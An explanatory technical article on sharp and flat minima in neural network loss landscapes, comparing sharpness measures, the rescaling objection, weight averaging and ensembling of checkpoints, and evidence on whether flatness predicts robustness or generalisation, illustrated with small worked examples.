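# Flat and sharp minima, loss basins, and the robustness of averaged and ensembled neural networks

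## Loss landscapes, averages and ensembles

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a given dataset. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the words that actually come next. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. It is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. A basin is a region of the landscape where the loss stays low.

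People who train a network usually end up with several versions of it, which they can combine by averaging the weights or the outputs. Both methods often lower the error on ordinary test data. A popular explanation is that the averaged network lies in a flatter region of the loss landscape and is therefore more robust. But averaging might only remove random noise that training left in the weights, which is useful but a much smaller benefit than robustness. Most disputes about flat minima and averaged models are about which explanation is right.

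### Weights, loss and training

Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step against it lowers the loss. An exact gradient over a large dataset costs too much to compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a few randomly drawn examples. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, gives the update as

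$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weights at step $k$, $g_k$ is the noisy estimate of the gradient (correct on average) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The batch size is the number of examples behind each estimate. A bigger batch cancels more of the noise, and a bigger learning rate turns whatever noise remains into bigger jumps, so the strength of the fluctuation (the noise scale) goes roughly as learning rate divided by batch size. Late in training the weights rattle around a minimum more than they approach it.

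SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 688 billion weights, trained with a peak learning rate of 0.00022 and 16,384 pieces of text per step, or about 64 million tokens (words or parts of words). Training used AdamW, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each weight separately. The learning rate rose briefly, stayed constant for most of training and then decayed. This schedule, called warmup-stable-decay, is now common, and it matters here because the weights rattle around less when the learning rate is lower.

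Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad data. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, narrower dataset. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) lists the usual stages of training a language model as pretraining, continual training, supervised fine-tuning (on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (on rewards for the model's own answers). Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training.

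### A bowl with two weights

Most of the geometry already appears in a network with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_1 x^2 + \lambda_2 y^2), \qquad \lambda_1 = 10,\ \lambda_2 = 0.1.$$

The gradient is $(10x,\ 0.1y)$, which vanishes only at the bottom, $(0,0)$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

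Its eigenvalues, 10 and 0.1, are the curvatures of the bowl along the two axes. The sharp direction is $x$. Moving one unit from the bottom raises the loss by 5 along $x$ and by 0.05 along $y$. Along the diagonal between them, the curvature is 5.05. Even in this simple example, the sharpness of the minimum depends on how it is measured, so claims about sharpness need to specify the measure.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. With the exact gradient, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 10\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - 0.1\eta$. At $\eta = 0.15$, $x$ flips sign and halves in magnitude at every step, whereas $y$ needs about 46 steps to halve. Above $\eta = 0.2$, which is $2/\lambda_1$, $x$ grows without limit and training diverges. In real networks, the largest eigenvalue tends to climb during gradient descent and then hover near $2/\eta$. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*,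 Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) take this as a reason to expect high learning rates to favour flatter solutions.

For a real network with weights $\theta$ and a small change $\Delta$, the bowl becomes an approximation:

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

After long training the gradient term is small, so changing the weights raises the loss by about half the squared length of the change times the curvature in its direction. A big change along a flat direction can therefore raise the loss less than a small change along a sharp one. The approximation fails for large changes, and Watts and colleagues warn that low curvature then doesn't guarantee a small rise in loss.

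### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Take $N$ networks of the same architecture with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. A weight average is a new network with weights

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and in the simplest case every $w_i$ is $1/N$. The result is one network, and using it costs one forward pass (one run of the input through the network). A prediction ensemble keeps all $N$ networks, runs each of them and averages the outputs, which costs $N$ forward passes.

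Averaging networks' weights generally gives a different result from averaging their predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The most common building block, the ReLU unit, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of a single such unit computes $f(x) = \max(0, wx)$, where $x$ is now the input. Suppose one copy has $w = 1$ and another has $w = -1$. Averaging their predictions gives $|x|/2$, but averaging their weights gives $w = 0$, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

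The damage depends on how far apart the copies are. Let the unit be $\max(0, x - b)$, with $b = 0$ in one copy and $b = 0.1$ in the other. The weight average has $b = 0.05$. Its output matches the ensemble's except for inputs between 0 and 0.1, where the two differ by at most 0.025. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are much more like this second pair.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) compared weight averaging and ensembling on checkpoints of a language model with 13 billion weights. The model's test scores fluctuated between checkpoints, and its answers to individual questions changed between right and wrong late into training. Averaging the weights of up to 20 recent checkpoints reduced the fluctuation, as did combining the checkpoints' answers by vote on tasks with a few fixed answer options. In one of the weight-averaging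 settings, the overall score rose from 0.477 to 0.483, and its standard deviation across late checkpoints fell from 0.006 to 0.004.

Their explanation is first-order. If the checkpoints are close together, the score of the averaged weights is about the average of the checkpoints' scores. This explains why averaging makes scores steadier, but not why it makes them higher. Higher scores require curvature. In the bowl, for example, checkpoints at $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$ each have a loss of 5.45. Their average, $(0, 3)$, has a loss of 0.45 because their opposite errors along the sharp direction cancel. The error of 3 along $y$, which both checkpoints share, remains.

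Averaging is now routine in language-model training. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights, NVIDIA compared many merges (the usual term for weight averages) and carried forward one that spanned 500 billion tokens of training. SK Telecom released the average of its last six checkpoints, weighted toward the later ones, as the A.X K2 base model. Training of the 32-billion-weight version of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) included two merges, first of separate runs from the middle of training and then of the last three checkpoints of a later stage on long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) follows the same recipe for the middle stage, with two runs on different sets of 100 billion tokens. Outside the laboratories, hobbyists merge models that other people fine-tuned for different tasks. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), reports that merges make up roughly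 30% of the models on one public leaderboard. Merging doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) evaluated 22 merges but kept the best single checkpoint instead.

### What a model can be robust to

A model is robust to something in particular. The first family of changes acts on the weights.

- **Noise.** Someone adds small random numbers to the weights. This rarely happens in deployment, but it makes a convenient stand-in for edits that nobody can list in advance.
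- **Quantisation.** Storing each weight in fewer bits makes a model smaller and often faster. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so each weight has to move to an allowed value nearby, usually with a separate scale for every small group of weights. In the bowl, a rounding error of 0.25 costs 0.31 along $x$ and 0.003 along $y$. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, study the usual case, in which the rounding happens after training has ended.
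- **Further training.** Fine-tuning moves the weights towards a new task, and the model may lose some of what it could do before. Watts and colleagues measure this forgetting as the loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning.

The second family changes the inputs and not the weights. Under distribution shift, a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data, for example because the photographs are noisier or a hospital has bought a new scanner. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, test for this by drawing a test set from a distribution $P'$ that differs from the training distribution $P$ in a specified way. Adversarial inputs, by contrast, are chosen by an attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker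 can change to a class of their choice, often with minimal changes to the input. A person may not notice the changes to an image. Robustness to shift is normally measured by average error over $P'$, while an attack is a search for the worst case near one input, so a model can perform well under shift and still fail badly under attack.

Flatness bears directly only on the first family, because the Hessian describes how the loss changes when the weights move and the data stay fixed. Inferring robustness to new inputs from flatness requires a further argument or an experiment.

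### Smoothed or robust

In this section, a model is smoothed if it has less training noise in its weights, or less curvature around them, as measured on data like the training data. It is robust if its error stays low under a named change of weights, data or inputs. A model can be both, but reports of averaging often measure smoothing and assert robustness. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* says that averaging nearby checkpoints usually makes the model flatter and therefore more robust, but its account of the merge gives no measurement of curvature and no error under any named change. Lower loss isn't enough to support this claim. In the bowl, the average at $(0, 3)$ has much lower loss than the two checkpoints but is no flatter, because the Hessian is the same everywhere.

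Some of the gain from averaging seems to come from removing noise. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA found that merged checkpoints beat ordinary ones by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. After a long decay of the learning rate, the ordinary checkpoints matched or passed the merged ones, as we would expect if averaging and decay mostly remove the same noise.

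Low loss on training-like data can't tell the two kinds of model apart. On the weight side the reason is elementary: the loss is the height of one point, and robustness depends on the heights around it. Watts and colleagues pretrained small language models either with AdamW or with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on the loss at a nearby, deliberately worsened point. The sharpness-aware models had similar or slightly worse pretraining loss. Yet after fine-tuning on computer code to the same level of skill, their pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1, against 0.5 for the AdamW models. The two measures can even move in opposite directions within one run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked the open model SmolLM3 and found that when its learning rate decayed, the loss on held-out data fell while the damage from 4-bit quantisation rose sharply. (They also found averaged models that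 quantised better than any of their ingredients, so averaging can bring real robustness to this particular change.)

The loss is an average over the test set, so it doesn't measure performance on inputs that never appear there. Suppose two features $u$ and $v$ are always equal in training, and the right answer is $u$. Then the predictor $au + (1-a)v$ has zero loss for any $a$. If $v$ is no longer related to $u$ in deployment, the predictor with $a = 1$ is still perfect, but the one with $a = 0$ is useless. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, varying only choices that left ordinary test performance unchanged, such as the random seed. The retrained models performed differently from one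 another on tests designed to probe other conditions.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in random seed, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. Each model then learned to compute the angle between two lines that connect cities, from examples with all four cities in the Americas or all four elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss was somewhat predictive (a correlation of −0.41), but choosing the models with the lowest loss would hardly have helped. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, 2 were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as a random draw would give. Accuracy on unmixed questions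 was no more useful for choosing a model, since models that failed on mixed questions did just as well on unmixed ones. The task is synthetic and the models are tiny, so the spread could well be smaller in large language models.

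## How sharpness is measured

To measure sharpness, researchers must choose which weight changes to consider and how to combine the resulting increases in loss into one number. Different choices can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Some choices give different values for two networks that compute the same function.

### Curvature at the minimum

The simplest measures summarise the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For a network with $D$ weights, the two usual summaries are the largest eigenvalue and the trace:

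$$\lambda_{\max}(H) = \lambda_1, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(H) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}.$$

The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction and doesn't measure the others. The trace is the total curvature, so it can be large because one direction is very sharp or because many are slightly sharp. A bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1 has a largest eigenvalue of 10 and a trace of 10.1.

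In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) searched a small neighbourhood of each minimum for the highest loss, because finding eigenvalues took too much computation. Most later work also measures how much the loss rises over some finite distance.

### Rises in loss over a finite distance

Worst-direction sharpness is the largest rise within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the weights. Random-direction sharpness is the average rise when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$:

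$$S_{\max} = \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta), \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \rho^2 I)}\, L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta).$$

At a minimum and for small $\rho$, worst-direction sharpness is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \lambda_{\max}$ and average sharpness is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \operatorname{tr}(H)$. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two behave differently away from a minimum. The gradient cancels out of the average, because $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ are equally likely, but it dominates the worst case. For a checkpoint from the middle of training, worst-direction sharpness may therefore mostly measure the slope. Worst-direction sharpness is also harder to compute than the average, and the usual method, gradient ascent, can only underestimate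 the true maximum.

The same $\rho$ can correspond to very different step lengths. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$ in each of $D$ weights has a length of about $\rho\sqrt{D}$, so with a million weights it is a thousand times longer than the longest step in a ball of radius $\rho$. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) scales the noise to length $\rho$, which divides the trace by $D$. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) averages the absolute change in loss over 100 random shifts. With absolute values, the gradient's contributions no longer cancel, so this measure also includes some of the slope.

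The choice of measure also affects training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is meant to use sharpness in the worst direction, which it approximates by the gradient direction, while the proof of its generalisation bound uses the average over directions. Wen and colleagues found that, among minima of equal loss and when the radius is small, the worst-direction objective favours a small largest eigenvalue, the gradient-direction objective a small smallest non-zero eigenvalue, and the average objective a small trace. SAM's actual update adds a further approximation, and it reduces the largest eigenvalue when gradients are exact and the trace when each batch has one example.

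### Random directions and the worst direction

Suppose a network has a million weights and a quadratic loss, with a curvature of 1,000 along one axis and 0.001 along each of the others. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of these curvatures, is about 2,000. A step of length 1 from the minimum in a random direction has, on average, a millionth of its squared length along each axis, so it raises the loss by an average of $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2000 / 10^6 = 0.001$. A step of the same length along the sharp axis raises the loss by 500.

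Suppose a second network has a curvature of 0.002 in every direction. Its trace is also 2,000, so its random-direction sharpness is the same as the first network's, but no step of length 1 can raise its loss by more than 0.001.

The relevant number depends on the source of the change to the weights. Noise unrelated to the loss typically has a thousandth of its length along the sharp axis. A step with a tenth of its length along that axis raises the loss by 5. So a change that correlates even weakly with the sharp directions can raise the loss far more than noise of the same size.

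Real networks seem to be closer to the lopsided example than to the even one. Keskar and colleagues found that around the minima they reached with large batches, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, with about 5% of the dimensions. They measured sharpness as the rise in loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss, and searched both over all the weights and in a random 100-dimensional subspace. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the search over all weights gave 925 after large-batch training and 8.7 after small-batch training. In the random subspace the values were 25 and 0.95. The large-batch minimum was sharper in both searches, by a factor of about 107 over all the weights and 26 in the subspace. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same contrast in language models, where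 the loss rises abruptly in the worst direction although most directions are safe.

### The rescaling objection

The best-known objection to all of these measures is in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies its output by $\alpha$. So if we multiply all the weights into a unit by $\alpha$ and divide all the weights out of it by $\alpha$, the network computes the same function. This changes the curvature of the loss but not the test error.

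Two weights are enough to see this. Let the network multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and let the only training example have input 1 and target 1. (A ReLU between the two weights would make no difference as long as $w_1$ is positive.) The loss and its Hessian at any minimum are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0$ and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At $(1, 1)$ the trace is 2. At $(10, 0.1)$ it is 100.01, although both networks simply return their input. A larger $\alpha$ makes the trace as large as one likes. No choice makes it smaller than 2, so in this example rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat.

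Dinh and colleagues prove this more generally for ReLU networks with a hidden layer. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen bound. Measuring sharpness over a finite distance doesn't help. Within $\rho = 0.1$ of $(1, 1)$, the loss rises by at most 0.011, but the ball of the same radius around $(10, 0.1)$ contains $(10, 0)$, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 0.5. Their proof for the worst-direction measure generalises this case by shrinking one layer until the ball reaches the point where that layer is zero.

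Sharpness in this sense therefore can't determine test error. The two could still be correlated among networks that people actually train, since training may never produce such lopsided weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether any measure of sharpness predicts test error.

The objection also doesn't apply when sharpness is used to measure robustness to weight changes of a fixed size. Adding 0.01 to $w_2$ raises the loss by 0.00005 at $(1, 1)$ and by 0.005 at $(10, 0.1)$, so the rescaled network is more fragile to such changes. If $w_2$ instead changes by 1% of its value, the loss rises by 0.00005 at both points. A measure that rescaling doesn't change is therefore suitable for proportional errors but not for errors of a fixed size.

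### Measures that ignore rescaling

In the example, the curvature along $w_1$ is $w_2^2$. Multiplying it by the squared weight gives $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is 1 at every minimum. When a weight grows by a factor of $\alpha$, the curvature along it shrinks by a factor of $\alpha^2$, so the product doesn't change. Most invariant measures build on this cancellation.

**Adaptive sharpness**, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *ASAM*, lets each weight move in proportion to its own size:

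$$\max_{\|T^{-1}\Delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta), \qquad T = \operatorname{diag}(|\theta_1|, \dots, |\theta_D|).$$

The ball becomes an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions of larger weights, and the measure is the increase in loss from the worst proportional change. For small $\rho$ it depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $H_{ij}|\theta_i||\theta_j|$. In the example every entry of that matrix is 1 at both points, so the measure rates them as equally sharp to leading order. Keskar and colleagues had earlier made a partial correction for weight scale by using a search box whose half-width for each weight is proportional to $|\theta_i| + 1$. The added 1 prevents the scales from cancelling exactly, so with a small box $(10, 0.1)$ still looks about 9 times as sharp as $(1, 1)$, compared with 50 times for the plain trace.

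**Relative flatness** applies to one layer at a time. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it for a layer with weight matrix $W$ and rows $w_s$ as

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'} \rangle \operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $s'$. With a single row, this is the squared weight norm times the trace. (Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum.)

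The formula has a direct interpretation. The layer receives a vector of features $\phi$ from the layers before it and computes $W\phi$. For any matrix $A$,

$$(W + WA)\,\phi = W(\phi + A\phi),$$

so a proportional change of the weights has the same effect as a proportional change of the features. Petzka and colleagues prove that at a minimum, small random shifts of the features by a fraction $\delta$ of their length raise the loss by about $\delta^2\kappa/2m$ on average, where $m$ is the number of features. The proof assumes that the correct label stays the same when the features shift. Relative flatness thus links a change of weights to a change of the data inside the network. It contains no information about how far the features move when the input itself changes.

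**The Fisher–Rao norm**, from Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, is based on the loss $\ell$ on single examples:

$$\|\theta\|_{\text{fr}}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta^\top \nabla_\theta \ell)^2\big] = (k+1)^2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\langle \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}, f \Big\rangle^2\Big].$$

The norm measures how fast the loss on an example changes when all the weights grow in proportion. The second expression holds for ReLU networks with $k$ hidden layers and no bias terms. It depends only on the outputs $f$ and the loss, so networks that compute the same function always get the same value. However, the norm provides little information about curvature in general, because it covers only the direction of $\theta$ itself. With absolute-error loss, it equals $k+1$ times the root-mean-square size of the outputs.

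Liang and colleagues leave open which distribution the average is taken over, and the choice can change the norm a lot. In the two-weight example, the gradient on the training label is zero, so the norm is zero if the average uses that label. If the labels are instead drawn from a distribution centered on the network's prediction with variance 1, the norm is 2.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | What it detects |
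|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | Curvature in the steepest direction |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 | Total curvature |
| Worst rise, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.011 | 0.50 | Damage from the worst change of a given length |
| Average rise, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.010 | 0.50 | Damage from random noise |
| Adaptive sharpness, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.011 | 0.011 | Damage from the worst proportional change |
| Relative flatness | 1 | 1 | Damage from shifts in a layer's features |
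| Fisher–Rao norm (labels from the model) | 2 | 2 | Sensitivity to scaling all weights together |

A remedy that takes less computation is to combine ordinary sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this in a generalisation bound, because rescalings that lower one often raise the other. But in the two-weight example, the squared weight norm equals the trace, so they rise together.

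### Symmetries that remain

Rescaling is one way to change the weights without changing the function. Reordering the hidden units is another, but it doesn't affect measured sharpness because it only renames the axes, whereas other symmetries do affect it.

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns a score for each class into probabilities and depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this shift doesn't change exact relative flatness but does change the popular simplification, squared norm times trace. For example, with two classes, one feature equal to 1, and last-layer weights 0 and $\log 2$, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, the exact value is 0.11, and the simplified value is 0.21. Adding 10 to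 both weights leaves the exact value at 0.11 but raises the simplified one to about 95. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the norm, which in this example makes the simplified value equal to the exact one.

Transformers have a larger symmetry than rescaling. Their attention layers compare positions in a text using two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which enter only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. Replacing them with $W_Q A$ and $W_K A^{-\top}$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$. Adaptive sharpness accounts for diagonal $A$, which is ordinary rescaling, but not for rotations. It perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so in the weights $(1, 0)$ the second weight can't move, but it can after a rotation turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$. In an attention head of width 64, $A$ has 4,096 free entries, and only 64 of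 them are on the diagonal. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suggest that this larger symmetry explains some of the confusing results on transformers. They propose a measure that treats all equivalent networks as a single point and follows curved paths between such points. To first order, it reduces to adaptive sharpness.

A network's confidence also distorts its measured sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large number pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. The network then looks flatter, although its predicted classes stay the same and only the probabilities become more extreme. Dividing the output scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss removes this effect.

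No correction to a sharpness measure works in every case. Dinh and colleagues note that choosing the coordinates for the weights freely can make almost any minimum look flat or sharp. A claim about flatness therefore always assumes a particular parameterization of the network.

### Radius and data

If the loss around each minimum is exactly quadratic, doubling the radius quadruples every rise in loss, so the radius doesn't affect comparisons. Real loss landscapes aren't exactly quadratic, so the radius can change which minimum measures as sharper. Suppose the loss around minimum A is $50w^2$ until it levels off at a loss of 0.01, and the loss around minimum B is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ throughout. A is a hundred times sharper at a radius of 0.01 (a rise of 0.005 against 0.00005), but B is fifty times sharper at a radius of 1 (0.5 against 0.01). If the concern is a large change in the weights, such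 as from long fine-tuning, the measurement at radius 0.01 is misleading.

In Keskar and colleagues' data, the measured difference in sharpness between large-batch and small-batch minima depends on the radius used. On a small network for handwritten digits, the large-batch minimum was about 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one at the larger of their two radii, and about 70 times as sharp at half that radius.

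Sharpness also depends on which examples go into the loss and how many go in at once. Many studies compute the worst direction separately for small subsets of $m$ examples and average the results, which they call $m$-sharpness. This can differ greatly from the sharpness of the full loss. Opazo uses a dataset of three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. A model with a single weight $w$ that predicts label 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ fits best at $w = \log 2$, where the probability is 2/3. The three examples' gradients cancel there, though none is zero. Moving $w$ by 0.1 raises the full loss by only 0.0011. If $w$ instead moves by 0.1 in the worst direction for each example separately, the average rise is 0.046, about forty times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the slopes of the individual losses rather than their curvature.

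Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture, and they do so on the same training points, without data augmentation (random alterations such as crops and flips). Otherwise the networks would lie on different loss surfaces.

### Why pictures of the landscape mislead

A typical picture of a loss landscape shows $L(\theta + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2)$ as a surface over $a$ and $b$, for two fixed directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. If the directions are random, the picture mostly shows random-direction sharpness. In the million-weight example, the curvature along a random direction is below 0.005 about 95% of the time. The picture would show a wide, gentle valley, and the direction whose curvature is 1,000 would not be visible.

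Rescaling also distorts pictures of the loss. On the same axes, the loss around $(10, 0.1)$ looks like a ravine compared with the loss around $(1, 1)$. A common correction scales each part of the random directions to the size of the weights in the corresponding part of the network. Kwon and colleagues point out that one version of adaptive sharpness uses the same normalisation. The correction makes two pictures easier to compare, but it doesn't show the missing directions.

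Deliberately chosen directions are more informative, but they only show how the loss changes along those directions. Keskar and colleagues plotted the loss along the line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution, and the loss was visibly sharper around the large-batch solution. Their searches over all the weights are much better evidence than these plots that large-batch solutions are sharper.

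### Volume when many curvatures are zero

Another natural idea is to measure the size of the basin. Dinh and colleagues formalise this as the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. For a bowl this region is an ellipsoid whose half-width along each axis is $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$, so its volume is proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon^{D/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_D}}.$$

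If a single curvature is zero, the formula gives infinity. In large networks many curvatures are zero or close to it, partly because of symmetries. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes how every hidden unit of a ReLU network can be rescaled on its own, which adds one flat direction per unit. Moving along these directions changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The actual volume can also be infinite. In the two-weight example, the low-loss region is an endless strip along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a ReLU network with non-zero layers has infinite volume in this sense, so we can't rank these minima by volume.

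Restricting the region to a bounded neighbourhood makes the volume finite, but the Hessian still isn't enough to compute it. The losses $x^2$ and $x^2 + y^4$ have the same Hessian at the origin, with curvatures 2 and 0. If the loss tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the low-loss area near the origin shrinks by a factor of 100 for $x^2$, 1,000 for $x^2 + y^4$, and 10,000 for the ordinary bowl $x^2 + y^2$. These areas scale as $\epsilon^{1/2}$, $\epsilon^{3/4}$ and $\epsilon^{1}$. The exponent is called the local learning coefficient, and a smaller one means that the low-loss region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. For large networks, researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the minimum.

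## Do flat minima generalise better?

A network generalises well if its error on new data is almost as low as its error on the training data. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap. Here, new data comes from the same distribution as the training set, so whether flat minima generalise better is a narrower question than whether they are robust.

### The argument from a shifted loss

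The training loss and the test loss are different functions of the same weights. The usual argument for flat minima assumes that, near a minimum, the test loss is approximately the training loss shifted slightly in weight space. Such a shift raises the loss only slightly where the surface is flat. So the flatter of two minima with equal training loss should have the lower test loss, provided that the measure of sharpness reflects the shifts that actually occur.

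If the test loss surface is the training loss surface shifted by a vector $s$, a network at the training minimum has an excess test loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}s^\top H s$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss at that minimum. In one dimension, a shift of 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.05 where the curvature is 10 and by 0.0005 where it is 0.1.

The first step is more doubtful, because the shift needn't be the same size at every minimum. For example, a network might multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with a target of 1 in training but 1.1 in the test. The lowest test loss lies on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1.1$, which is about 0.069 away from the training minimum at $(1, 1)$ but only 0.010 away from the one at $(10, 0.1)$. The second minimum is 50 times as sharp, but its shift is about a seventh as long, and the test loss is 0.005 at both because the two networks compute the same function.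 This is the rescaling objection again, so the argument only works for minima with shifts of similar size.

Which measure of sharpness better indicates generalisation depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a small model that predicts $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$, where each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights. With a suitable correction for rescaling, the average sharpness of a minimum is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and the worst-direction sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ are therefore flatter on average than $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ (1 against 2), but sharper in the worst direction (1 against 0.5). Low average sharpness is a good sign if the right answer depends on only a few inputs, while low worst-direction sharpness is a better one if it depends on all of them.

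### Short descriptions and large batches

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) gave a different reason to prefer flatness, based on the number of bits needed to describe a network. If we tolerate a rise in loss of $\epsilon$, a weight with curvature $\lambda$ can be off by $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ in either direction. A weight with a hundred times the curvature therefore needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits. As Keskar and colleagues restate the argument, models with shorter descriptions generalise better, so flat minima should too. However, this is a general preference for simple hypotheses, and the number of bits depends on the code used for the weights.

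Keskar and colleagues revived interest in the idea with experiments on batch size. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both batch sizes produced networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the small-batch networks always did better on test data. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits to 5.3 points for a deep network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs. Test accuracy didn't rise and then fall during training, so overfitting from training too long didn't cause the difference. The large-batch minima were also much sharper. They proposed that noise in small-batch gradients knocks the weights out of narrow basins.

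One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. Adding data augmentation and two other changes to large-batch training reduced the gap in accuracy, even though the minima remained relatively sharp.

Others questioned whether large batches hurt generalisation at all. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes longer training as the remedy. A large-batch run makes fewer updates per pass over the data, and its weights end up closer to where they started. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments removed the gap completely by adjusting the number of updates. When researchers raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and warmed it up gradually, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

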